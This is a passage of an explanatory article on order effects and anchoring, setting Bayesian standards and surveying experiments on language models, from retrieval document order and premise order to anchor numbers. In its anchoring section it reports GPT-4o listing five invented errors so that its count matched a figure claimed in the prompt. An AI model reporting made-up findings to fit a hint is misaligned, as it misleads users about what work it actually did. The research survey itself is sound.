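# Order effects and anchoring on early evidence in reasoning systems, and how to detect them

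## How evidence should add up, whatever its order

An *order effect* is a change in a conclusion that comes only from the order of the evidence. *Anchoring* is a related fault, in which a starting value or suggestion influences a later judgment more than its information justifies. Psychologists first described both in people. Researchers now look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in agents, which let a language model search, use tools and act over many steps. To call either one a fault, we need a standard for how evidence should combine, and the usual one is Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in.

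### Two complaints and a laboratory test

Suppose a farmhouse well is equally likely to be contaminated or safe. Two neighbours independently complain that the water tastes odd. Well water often tastes odd for harmless reasons, so each complaint is only twice as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is safe. A laboratory then tests a sample and finds no contamination. The test misses some contamination, but this result is ten times as likely if the well is safe as if it is contaminated.

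The belief held before an item of evidence is the *prior*, and the belief held after it is the *posterior*. Both are easiest to handle as *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of an item is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it measures how strong the item is. For the claim "the well is contaminated" the three ratios are 2, 2 and 1/10. Bayes' theorem then takes a short form:

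$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Even odds are 1, so the final odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × 1/10 = 0.4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The well is probably fine, although two of the three items point the other way.

Here is the belief after each item, in two orders:

| Order | After one item | After two | After all three |
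|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, neighbour, laboratory | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory, neighbour, neighbour | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Halfway through, one reader is at 0.80 and the other at 0.17. Neither has made a mistake, because they have seen different evidence so far. An error would show only in the last column, where both have seen all the same evidence.

Logarithms show why, because they turn multiplication into addition, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), each neighbour contributes about +3 and the laboratory −10, for a total of −4. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, states the general principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not influence what it is reasonable to believe based on it. A program that keeps such sums needs almost no extra work to be order-invariant. *BaRe-Mem*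 (2026), which describes a Bayesian memory for agents that consult other sources, proves order invariance in a few lines. Its memory adds each verified observation to two running totals, which come out the same whatever order the observations arrive in.

The likelihood ratios are hard to estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents a forecasting agent that adds up log-odds in this way and uses a language model to assess each new item. Prompting the model for the log-ratio directly gave inflated weights, often with the wrong sign, so the agent instead has it score separately, from 0 to 10, how typical the item would be under each hypothesis. The agent also keeps its running probability out of the model's prompt at that step. If that probability influenced the weight of the next item, the weight would depend on earlier items, and the total would no longer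 be guaranteed to be the same in every order.

### Hard cases

Order invariance applies only to the same evidence presented in different orders, and in most apparent exceptions the evidence has changed.

Suppose the laboratory took its sample in March, a flood came in June, and the neighbours complained in September. The old test now bears less on the present state of the water, and a reader who learned that the dates ran the other way round should reach a different conclusion. Statisticians call observations *exchangeable* when every reordering has the same joint probability, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) gives time series as the obvious failure. But what matters here is the order of events in the world. Print the dates beside the items, shuffle the lines on the page, and nothing relevant has changed. (Leave the dates off and a reader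 may sensibly guess that the last line is the latest news, so a gap between two orders of undated items is weak evidence of a fault.)

When the speaker chooses the order, the order can itself be evidence. Suppose the seller of the farm, who knows the state of the well, presents the three items. He opens with the laboratory certificate nine times out of ten when the well is good, but only six times out of ten when it is bad, because he fears questions about it. His choice of opening is then a fourth piece of evidence. Opening with the certificate has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and opening with something else has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The final probability of contamination is 0.21 if he opens with the certificate and 0.62 if he doesn't, and a reader would be right to adjust their estimate accordingly.

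*Updating Probabilities* (2014) works out when a reasoner may update on the content of a message alone. Roughly, the process that produced the message must make it equally likely in every situation compatible with it. Randomly shuffling the items meets this condition as far as order goes, but a language model cannot tell a shuffled prompt from an arranged one unless the prompt includes that information, and human writers do arrange things. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) adds a case in which the order of asking changes the answers. A pundit gives a serious opinion if the interviewer comes to him first, but wild views if the interviewer has already talked to his rival. An agent that questions people or other agents could run into this. The two orders give it different evidence, so order invariance does not apply.

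Dependence between items looks like an exception and isn't one. Suppose the second neighbour merely repeats whatever the first one says. The two complaints together are then worth 2, where independent complaints would be worth 4, and the final probability drops from 0.29 to 0.17. Whichever complaint a reader meets first carries the ratio of 2, and the other carries a ratio of 1, which is to say nothing. Credit moves between the items with their order, but the total stays put, because the joint probability of two items factors either way:

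$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid E_1,H)=P(E_2\mid H)\,P(E_1\mid E_2,H)$$

A system can count a repeated report as new evidence, or it can let the order of presentation change the total weight of the evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) treats these errors separately, with one training objective for invariance to repetition and another for consistency across presentation orders. Its method, LQET, is given the links between each report and its parent report, so it does not have to infer which reports repeat others.

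The real exception concerns evidence that is itself uncertain. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats the new item as something the reasoner now knows for sure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for cases like seeing something by candlelight, where an observer comes away with a new probability for some proposition *E* and no certainty about it. In *Jeffrey conditioning* the observer sets the probability of *E* to a new value *x* and adjusts every other belief *H* to match:

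$$P'(H)=P(H\mid E)\,x+P(H\mid \text{not-}E)\,(1-x)$$

Suppose two people glance at a test strip in bad light. One person's report sets the probability that the strip turned blue to 0.8, and the other's sets it to 0.3. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) show in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* that a second report of this kind on the same variable overwrites the first, so the final probability is 0.3 or 0.8, depending on who looked last.

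Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, attributes this order dependence to a mistaken idea of what the observer learned. A new probability of 0.8 reflects both the glance and everything the observer believed beforehand, as Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The glance's own contribution is the ratio of new odds to old odds, called the *Bayes factor*, which in ordinary updating is the likelihood ratio. If each glance started from even odds, the factors are 4 and 3/7. Their product is 12/7, which from even odds gives a probability of 0.63 in either order. Hartry Field had published a repair along these lines in 1978.

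Pettigrew and Weisberg reach the same conclusion by asking how to merge opinions. Suppose a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance reads a columnist who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives about 73%. A second columnist says 20%. A reader who splits the difference each time ends at 40% if the 20% estimate comes last and at 55% if it comes first. Multiplying the odds gives 40% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that among merging rules with four fairly mild properties (the most restrictive is that both parties count equally), only multiplication guarantees that order never matters. Gardiner raises a similar objection to the view that people should move towards each peer who disagrees with them. A machine that averages each new item with its current opinion will have an order effect by construction, even if every step looks reasonable.

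### What a language model's belief is

A language model computes its output from a *context*, which is all the text it has been given, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far, rather than by adding up log-odds in a ledger. It breaks that text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the context and starts again. Many models write a *reasoning trace*, which is working text that comes before the answer. The trace joins the context too, so the answer depends on it as well as on the original evidence. Each item of evidence therefore has a position in the context, and nothing guarantees that its position won't affect the answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that pretrained models do not, in general, satisfy the identities that an exact Bayesian predictor would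 satisfy on exchangeable data.

*BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates that a questioner elicits from it, and belief updating as the changes in those estimates when evidence is added to the prompt. Here, *expressed belief* similarly means the probability or answer that a model gives, or that a researcher reads from its output. It does not imply anything about the model's inner state.

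How closely a model's beliefs follow the evidence can depend on how those beliefs are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models evidence about a biased coin, either as a written record of tosses or as a count of heads and tails, which an ideal observer would treat as the same evidence. They measured the models' beliefs both by the probability of heads as the next token and by an explicit estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability followed the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it fully. When a source stated the rate instead, the slope was 0.01. In contrast, the explicit estimates of the three smallest models followed a stated rate well but the record only weakly, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32.

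Two expressed beliefs can also match but respond differently to new evidence. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should move the first belief much further. Li and colleagues measured this resistance to change by adding new tosses and seeing how far the estimate moved. For a Bayesian, 64 old tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones. Across the nine models, they counted for as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest model (397 billion parameters) was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the figure moved to between 58 and 67 for both forms. However, their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

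Looking inside the model does not obviously settle what it "really" believes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained linear probes (simple predictors) on a model's internal activations to recover its beliefs and its policy (how it chooses). Behaviour was closer to the Bayesian standard where a probe recovered the policy better, but not where it recovered the beliefs better.

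### Too little updating is a different fault

In an experiment Ward Edwards reported in 1968, people considered two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Someone picked a bag and drew twelve chips from it, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Most people put the chance that it was the mostly red bag at about 0.7, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.97. Edwards called this *conservatism*, meaning that people update in the right direction but too little, on all evidence alike.

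Conservatism and order effects are easy to confuse, because both leave strong evidence with less influence than it deserves. A little algebra separates them. The economist Grether proposed in 1980 to let prior odds and likelihood ratios carry different weights, a form that *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) applies to experimental subjects. Write *L* for log-odds and *ℓ* for the log-likelihood ratio of the newest item, and apply the two weights at every step:

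$$L_{k}=a\,L_{k-1}+b\,\ell_{k}$$

A Bayesian has *a* = *b* = 1. If *b* is one half and *a* is still 1, every item loses half its force. For the well, the final probability rises from 0.29 to 0.39 in both orders, which is too small a change from the starting point. If *a* is one half and *b* is 1, each step halves the weight of everything before it, so older items count for less. The probability of contamination is then 0.14 if the laboratory result comes last and 0.61 if it comes first. In the second case, two vague complaints outweigh the one good test, which is a priority error (weak evidence overriding strong). Values of *a* above 1 favour early items by the same mechanism. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also separates these two effects in its model of people's trust in an AI system, using one parameter to shrink all evidence and another to discount older evidence.

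A third pattern, between the other two, is giving extra weight to signals that agree with the current belief. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found this bias in people. It tested separately for conservatism by checking whether their log-odds moved by less than the Bayesian 0.4055 per signal. Since the current belief depends on what came first, extra weight on agreeing signals can produce an order effect even when memory doesn't fade.

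In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared the shift in a model's log-odds with the log-likelihood ratio computed from the same model's token probabilities. A typical item asked whether a speaker's favourite author was Shakespeare or Jane Austen, given a remark about the speaker's tastes. Every model they tested shifted less than Bayes' theorem requires. In the ten models with tabulated figures, the slope of the shift against the ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be Bayesian, and larger models mostly had higher slopes. But these were base models without chat training, none above about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues suspect that part of the shortfall arises because the remarks are much less probable pieces of text than the writers' names.

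Newer models tested in a harder setting tend to update too much rather than too little. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a biological hypothesis and then up to sixteen experimental results, one at a time. They recorded the change in stated log-odds after each result. They report that the updates were larger than the actual truth of the hypotheses justified, and that the order of the results also had an effect. This is compatible with the earlier finding of conservatism, which compared updates with the model's own likelihoods rather than with outcomes. Still, it would be rash to assume that the 2025 finding applies to current systems.

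Small updates can also come from reasonable distrust of a source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that someone who suspects a source of being uninformative will update less than its stated accuracy implies, and will still be consistent. Suppose the laboratory's clean result had a probability of 0.09 from a bad well and 0.9 from a good one, a ratio of 1/10. A one-in-five chance that the laboratory reported at random weakens that ratio to about 1/5. A tester who sees a model discount the laboratory's result has to rule out such distrust before calling the small update conservatism. Distrust cannot explain why a model reaches different conclusions when the same three items are reordered, because it weakens the test result equally in both orders.

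## Primacy and recency effects

A *primacy effect* gives too much weight to items that come early, and a *recency effect* gives too much to items that come late. In the well example, the right probability of contamination is 0.29 in every order. A reader shows a recency effect if the laboratory's clean result reassures them more when it comes last than when it comes first, and a primacy effect if the reverse is true. A single answer isn't enough to detect either effect, because someone who ends at 0.14 may trust laboratories more than the example assumes. Only a comparison with another order shows whether position affected the answer.

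Psychologists have found both effects in people. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave participants a list of words describing a person. The earlier words shaped participants' impressions more, whether the favourable or the unfavourable words came first. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes two later studies with opposite results. In the study by López and colleagues, people rated a symptom as a better predictor of a disease when the cases supporting that link came last. In Yates and Curley's 1986 study, the early cases had more influence on people's judgments of whether two things tended to occur together.

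Memory researchers use "primacy" and "recency" differently, to mean that people recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Language models sometimes show a similar "lost in the middle" effect, in which they use information better when it is near the beginning or end of a long input. Earlier studies had not found this effect consistently. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) report that its strength depends on how much of the context window (the longest text a model can take in at once) the input fills.

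A model's answer can depend on the order of the evidence because the model misses an item, as well as because it gives an item the wrong weight. If a model misses a laboratory result on page 90 of a long file, it will answer without weighing that result, and moving the result to page 1 will change the answer. A model is much less likely to miss an item when the evidence is only three sentences long. Most of the experiments below use a few short items, so they are mainly evidence about weighting.

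### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential account of order effects in people in 1992. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person starts from the belief held so far and adjusts it for each new item:

$$B_k = B_{k-1} + w_k\,s_k$$

Here $B_k$ is the belief after item *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_k$ is the item's value, from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly for it). The weight $w_k$ depends on the old belief:

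$$w_k=\begin{cases}\beta\,(1-B_{k-1}) & \text{if the item supports the claim}\\ \alpha\,B_{k-1} & \text{if the item opposes it}\end{cases}$$

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to opposing and supporting evidence. With full sensitivity (both equal to 1), a supporting item worth +0.5 closes half the distance to certainty, and an opposing item worth −0.5 removes half of whatever belief there is. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the consequence: the larger the current belief, the greater the impact of the same piece of opposing evidence. (They call the current belief an "anchor", but the word implies no fault here.)

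Suppose a person at 0.5 meets one item of each kind:

| Order | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, then −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| −0.5, then +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The two items are equally strong, but the one that comes last has more influence on the final belief. This recency effect arises without any forgetting. The opposing item lowers belief by 0.25 when it comes first and by 0.375 when it comes second, because by then the supporting item has raised belief and there is more to remove.

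If the supporting item is worth *p* and the opposing item −*n*, the two orders end exactly αβ*pn* apart, whatever the starting belief. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap grows with the strength of the items. It disappears when both items point the same way, because two supporting items worth *p* and *q* leave a fraction (1−*p*)(1−*q*) of the distance to certainty in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports an experiment whose results fit the prediction for mixed evidence. Recency effects appeared when the items conflicted, and they were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effects persisted even after participants had received training meant to help them understand the task.

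In Bayesian terms, the error is that an item's strength depends on what the person believed when it arrived. The move from 0.5 to 0.75 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. An opposing item with a ratio of 1/3 should return the belief to 0.5, and the two items should lead to the same belief in reverse order. In the belief-adjustment model, the opposing item has the effect of a ratio of 1/3 when the belief is 0.5, but 1/5 when it is 0.75.

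This is enough to produce a priority error. Weaken the supporting item to +0.4 and put it last, and the person goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then up to 0.55, so they end up favouring the claim although the stronger item opposed it. (The human bias described in the previous section, extra weight for signals that agree with the current belief, pulls the other way and tends to favour early items.)

### When the question comes

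The equation above describes someone who revises after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn also considered people who give only one judgment, at the end. On their account, such a person can form an impression from the first item and then make a single adjustment for all the later items. If the adjustment is too small, the first item keeps too much influence, which is a primacy effect.

For short, simple tasks, the model therefore predicts recency when people are asked for their belief after each item and primacy when they are asked only at the end. For complex tasks, it predicts recency either way, because people find it hard to hold many items in mind for a single adjustment and instead revise their belief after each one.

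Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested both ways of asking with a summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother tried for the deaths of her two baby sons. The 159 participants saw four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, one set before the other. Those who judged after every item showed recency. Their average final estimate of the probability of guilt was 0.67 if the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 if it came first, and their verdicts also depended on the order.

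Participants who judged each set as a whole showed no reliable order effect. For a single final judgment, the model predicts primacy in simple tasks and recency in complex ones, so this result fits neither prediction. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants built one coherent story from all the evidence, which would make its order matter little. However, this group also gave a judgment between the two sets, so the result is not a strict test of the model's predictions for a single final judgment.

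In a second experiment, participants judged the first set item by item and the second set all at once. The final averages were about 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with it first, a difference that was not statistically reliable. So the recency effect seems to depend on judging the *late* items one at a time.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. They used the answers to compute what Bayes' theorem would give each participant at the next step. In the group that judged item by item, the stated and computed beliefs did not differ reliably at any stage, in either order. Yet the same group had a clear order effect. If each step was roughly Bayesian, the participants' estimates of the evidence must themselves have depended on the order. A language model could also combine its estimates correctly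 while the estimates themselves depend on the order.

The timing of a question also changes the text a language model answers from. If a user asks after every item in one conversation, the context includes the model's earlier answers, which can influence later ones, whereas if the user asks once, it contains only the evidence. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths report that many models diverge from human behaviour in how timing affects them, and that positional biases are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. A tester therefore can't use predictions about humans to infer which way a model will err, and shouldn't assume that a newer release is less biased.

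The order of the questions can affect a model's answers even when the evidence stays the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different probability estimates depending on whether they had to state the likelihoods before or after the prior and the posterior. Changing the wording of one scenario had no detectable effect on the posteriors. A tester who asks for the likelihoods in order to compute a Bayesian answer, as Qiao and Lagnado did with people, may therefore change the belief being tested.

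### Order experiments on language models

Many chatbots answer questions by *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for documents and places them in the model's context with the question. For contested questions, the documents often disagree. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) presents GroupQA, a dataset built to study this, with 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other.

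Naphade first recorded the probability each model gave to "yes" with no documents, as its prior. To test order effects, Naphade then gave each model a balanced pair of documents, one for each side, and compared the two orders. Because both orders contain the same pair, any difference in how persuasive the documents are cancels out. All four models in the main experiments (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, a Gemini 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) were more likely to keep their prior answer if the document supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping it was 3.5% higher. This primacy effect is small, but the model switched its answer on only 12.1% of the questions when given the full set of documents.

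Naphade suggests that early text acts as an anchor. There is a more charitable reading. Search engines usually put the best match first, and the prompt numbered the documents but left out their sources and dates. A model that takes "Document 1" for the top search result has some reason to give it more weight. The order test can't separate these explanations. Either way, a retrieval system that ranks pages by relevance would give extra influence to pages that are merely relevant. (GroupQA also has labels for the strength of each document, but Naphade left them out of the experiments as too subjective, so the order result doesn't show early weak evidence beating late strong evidence.)

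Naphade found that asking the models to reason step by step moved their probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But the models had already answered when they were asked to reason, so this is weak evidence about models that reason first. Igoe and colleagues provide a better test by comparing the same model with and without a reasoning trace before it states a probability. They reordered the items in a fixed set of biological results. The reasoning trace reduced the primacy bias by about 0.5 decibans, both in the original model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and after further training for accurate probabilities.

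The largest primacy bias among the trained versions was 1.01 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 1.26 and moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. For comparison, one neighbour's complaint about the well was worth 3 decibans. The bias is modest, but the version that showed it, a classifier that outputs a number directly instead of writing one, also had the best overall forecasts. A developer who checked only forecast accuracy would therefore have picked the version most affected by order.

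Igoe and colleagues found larger errors with a second consistency check. The weight a model gives to a supporting result and a matched refuting result together should equal the sum of the weights it gives each alone. The classifier was off by 4.16 decibans, about four times its primacy bias. Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without a reasoning trace was off by 7.54, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers, here accurate probabilities) brought the error below 1. A model can therefore combine evidence badly in ways that swapping the order would barely reveal.

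The experiments so far made clear how a model should respond to a reordering, but not what its final belief should be. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models a few points from an unknown curve, one at a time, and had them predict the rest. As a control, they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits curves and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. With its settings fixed, its final prediction depends on which points it has received, but not on their order. Lei and Cooper ranked the points by how much each would reduce the control's uncertainty, then revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. The models gave only numbers, with no reasoning trace.

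The Gaussian process became steadily more certain and reached the same final state in every order. The language models' confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens in their answers, fell at first and then recovered. It reached its lowest point later when the least informative points came first than when the most informative did, and in the meantime the models kept a poor initial guess with high confidence. Their final predictions could also differ when the same points came in a different order.

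Lei and Cooper attribute the dip in confidence to the models' own revision of their beliefs, since exact observations can only rule curves out. But a reasoner that is unsure what kind of curve it faces can rightly become less certain after a surprising point. The Gaussian process here cannot, because with fixed settings its uncertainty depends on where the points lie, not on their values. Uncertainty about the kind of curve does not justify the differences in the final predictions.

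In other runs, Lei and Cooper inserted a point that contradicted the rest. Accuracy dropped abruptly and recovered least when the contradiction came late. This resembles a recency effect but is weaker evidence of one. They placed the contradictory point where the control was confident at that stage, so the midway and late versions may have used different points.

Models sometimes update well over several turns. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tracked the beliefs of seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence accumulated over a conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden structure behind the evidence, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. But this improvement did not reliably carry over to their predictions about the outcome.

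A difference between orders is harder to interpret when the sources of evidence are language models. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a simulated paediatrician who consults a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist, all played by language models. The strength of the paediatrician's belief in a diagnosis depended on the order of the consultations. The rheumatologist's belief also depended on whether the psychiatrist or the neurologist had come before. If the specialists' opinions change with the order, the paediatrician receives different evidence in each one. To measure an order effect in the paediatrician alone, an experimenter would have to record the specialists' reports once and replay them in different orders.

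### The order of options

Researchers also use "order effect" for a bias toward an option because of its position in a list. For example, a model asked to pick the stronger of two job applicants may favor the one listed first. The applicants are options rather than evidence, so this preference does not show how the model would weigh early and late evidence about a single claim.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of résumés and pairs of wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared only options within the same tier. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The tier at which the preference switched varied by model. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position only in the top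 tier, while Llama 3 8B favoured it in the top two. A study would therefore have reported primacy if it used only strong candidates and recency if it used only weak ones. With three options, the models sometimes favoured the middle one, and GPT-4o-mini picked the middle colour every time in one of the lower tiers.

A model that always picks the first option may have no preference and be using position to break the tie, which is fairly harmless. Or it may prefer one option but lose that preference when the order changes. Yin and colleagues distinguish these cases using the *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model almost always takes the most probable token, so a small bias towards one position can decide every choice.

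In one illustration, option *a* has a value of 5, option *b* has a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so the model appears indifferent between *a* and *b*. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value reveals the preference for *b*, because *a* then wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, while *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first.

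In the colour experiments, every model at temperature 0 chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve model-tier combinations showed a significant preference for one colour, so the order at temperature 0 was overriding real but weak preferences. Position also mattered more than gender in most of the résumé comparisons.

These models are old, but newer ones may still have the bias. @LechMazur (2026), who created a benchmark in which models compare pairs of stories, reported in an April social-media thread that models picked the story shown first 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to position, at 66%. Many models also rated the first story higher, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, which suggests that order affects more than how they break ties. These figures cover only one task, and a thread is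 weaker evidence than a paper that fully describes its methods.

### The order of premises

In deduction, every premise is certain, so there is nothing to weigh. From "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true", it follows that C is true, in whatever order the three sentences stand. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that the order nevertheless made a great difference to the models of the day. They generated problems whose proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules and listed the rules in different orders. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. With 12 rules and no irrelevant ones, the four models scored as follows:

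| Model | Order of the proof | Shuffled | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

PaLM 2-L's score fell by about 30 percentage points when the rules appeared in reverse order. On shorter proofs, the two weaker models' scores sometimes fell by more than 40 points. Adding irrelevant rules lowered the scores further and, for the two stronger models, widened the gaps between orders.

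The models' errors explain much of this. The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared, and when they could not yet use the next rule, they often made up the fact it needed. Shuffling the rules makes the next useful one harder to find, so the models produce an invalid proof or wrongly claim that no proof exists. This differs from a primacy effect on belief, in which the model favours what it read first.

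Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school arithmetic problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. Their method probably exaggerates the drop, because a program tried different orders until it found one that made a model fail, and the people rewriting the problems could use that order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

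These figures are dated because the four models were built before developers commonly trained models to write long reasoning traces, although the prompt for the logic problems did ask for each step of the derivation. A model that writes out its reasoning at length can copy the rules out in a usable order before applying them, which would remove the main difficulty. The 2024 percentages don't show how much of the effect remains in such models, so it needs to be measured again.

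## Anchoring on a starting value

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45% (as reported in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026). The wheel had no connection with the United Nations, so the number should not have affected the estimates.

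The number that influences the estimate is the *anchor*. The usual measure of its influence, from a 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, is the *anchoring index*:

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{estimate after high anchor}-\text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}$$

Suppose one group sees an anchor of 100 and typically answers 220, while another sees 500 and typically answers 340. The estimates differ by 120 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 0.3. An index of 0 means changing the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. The index does not measure accuracy, so someone who answers 50 after either anchor has an index of 0 even if the right answer is 280.

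### When a number should move an estimate

Unlike a test for an order effect, a test for anchoring can keep the order the same and change the number. The wheel is just as likely to stop at 65 whatever the true percentage is, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave belief unchanged wherever it appears. An anchor can distort an estimate even from the last line of a prompt. Anchoring and order effects overlap when an early piece of real evidence, such as an agent's first search result, becomes a starting point from which the agent adjusts too little, producing a primacy effect.

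Some numbers deserve influence. Suppose a reader's own estimate of a quantity is 280, with a typical error of 100, and an independent source with a typical error of 150 gives another figure. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the best combined estimate gives the source a weight of

$$w=\frac{100^2}{100^2+150^2}\approx 0.31$$

The reader should then answer about 348 if the source gives 500 and about 225 if it gives 100. The anchoring index is 0.31, almost the same as in the first example. An index of that size is exactly right for a number from this source, though it would be a fault for a number from a wheel.

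An experimenter can therefore learn more by presenting the same number as random in one prompt and as reliable in another. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions, using anchors of 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other attributed it to a reliable reference source. Jhang computed the index on logarithms, so it measures ratios. The two anchors differ by a factor of 2.25, so if the estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, the index is 0.5. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for sourced numbers shows how much a model distinguishes between them.

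The six model configurations responded differently. Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 for random numbers, which means its estimates moved almost as far as the numbers did. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, and the indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. A model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore a source that is wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a small difference between the two versions is not necessarily a fault. Jhang also describes AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them through different parts of the prompt.

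The effect of a number in an instruction is harder to classify. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the mistakes in 123 short passages from essays. In one prompt, Yang claimed that the passage had exactly two more errors than it did, and in another, exactly two fewer. The claimed counts therefore differed by four errors, and the counts reported by four GPT and Claude models moved by 3.28 to 3.74 errors, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. Two Gemini models moved by only 0.14 and 0.21. But the Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang does not treat their small shifts as evidence of robustness.

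Yang notes that the design cannot distinguish anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. A user who states an exact count presumably has a reason for it, and a good proofreader would look harder after hearing a high number. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one real error when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt claimed six, it listed that error and five false ones, including spaces that did not exist. Following the hint this way is a fault whatever the mechanism, because the model matched the claimed number without finding any more of the real errors.

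### How far anchors move language models

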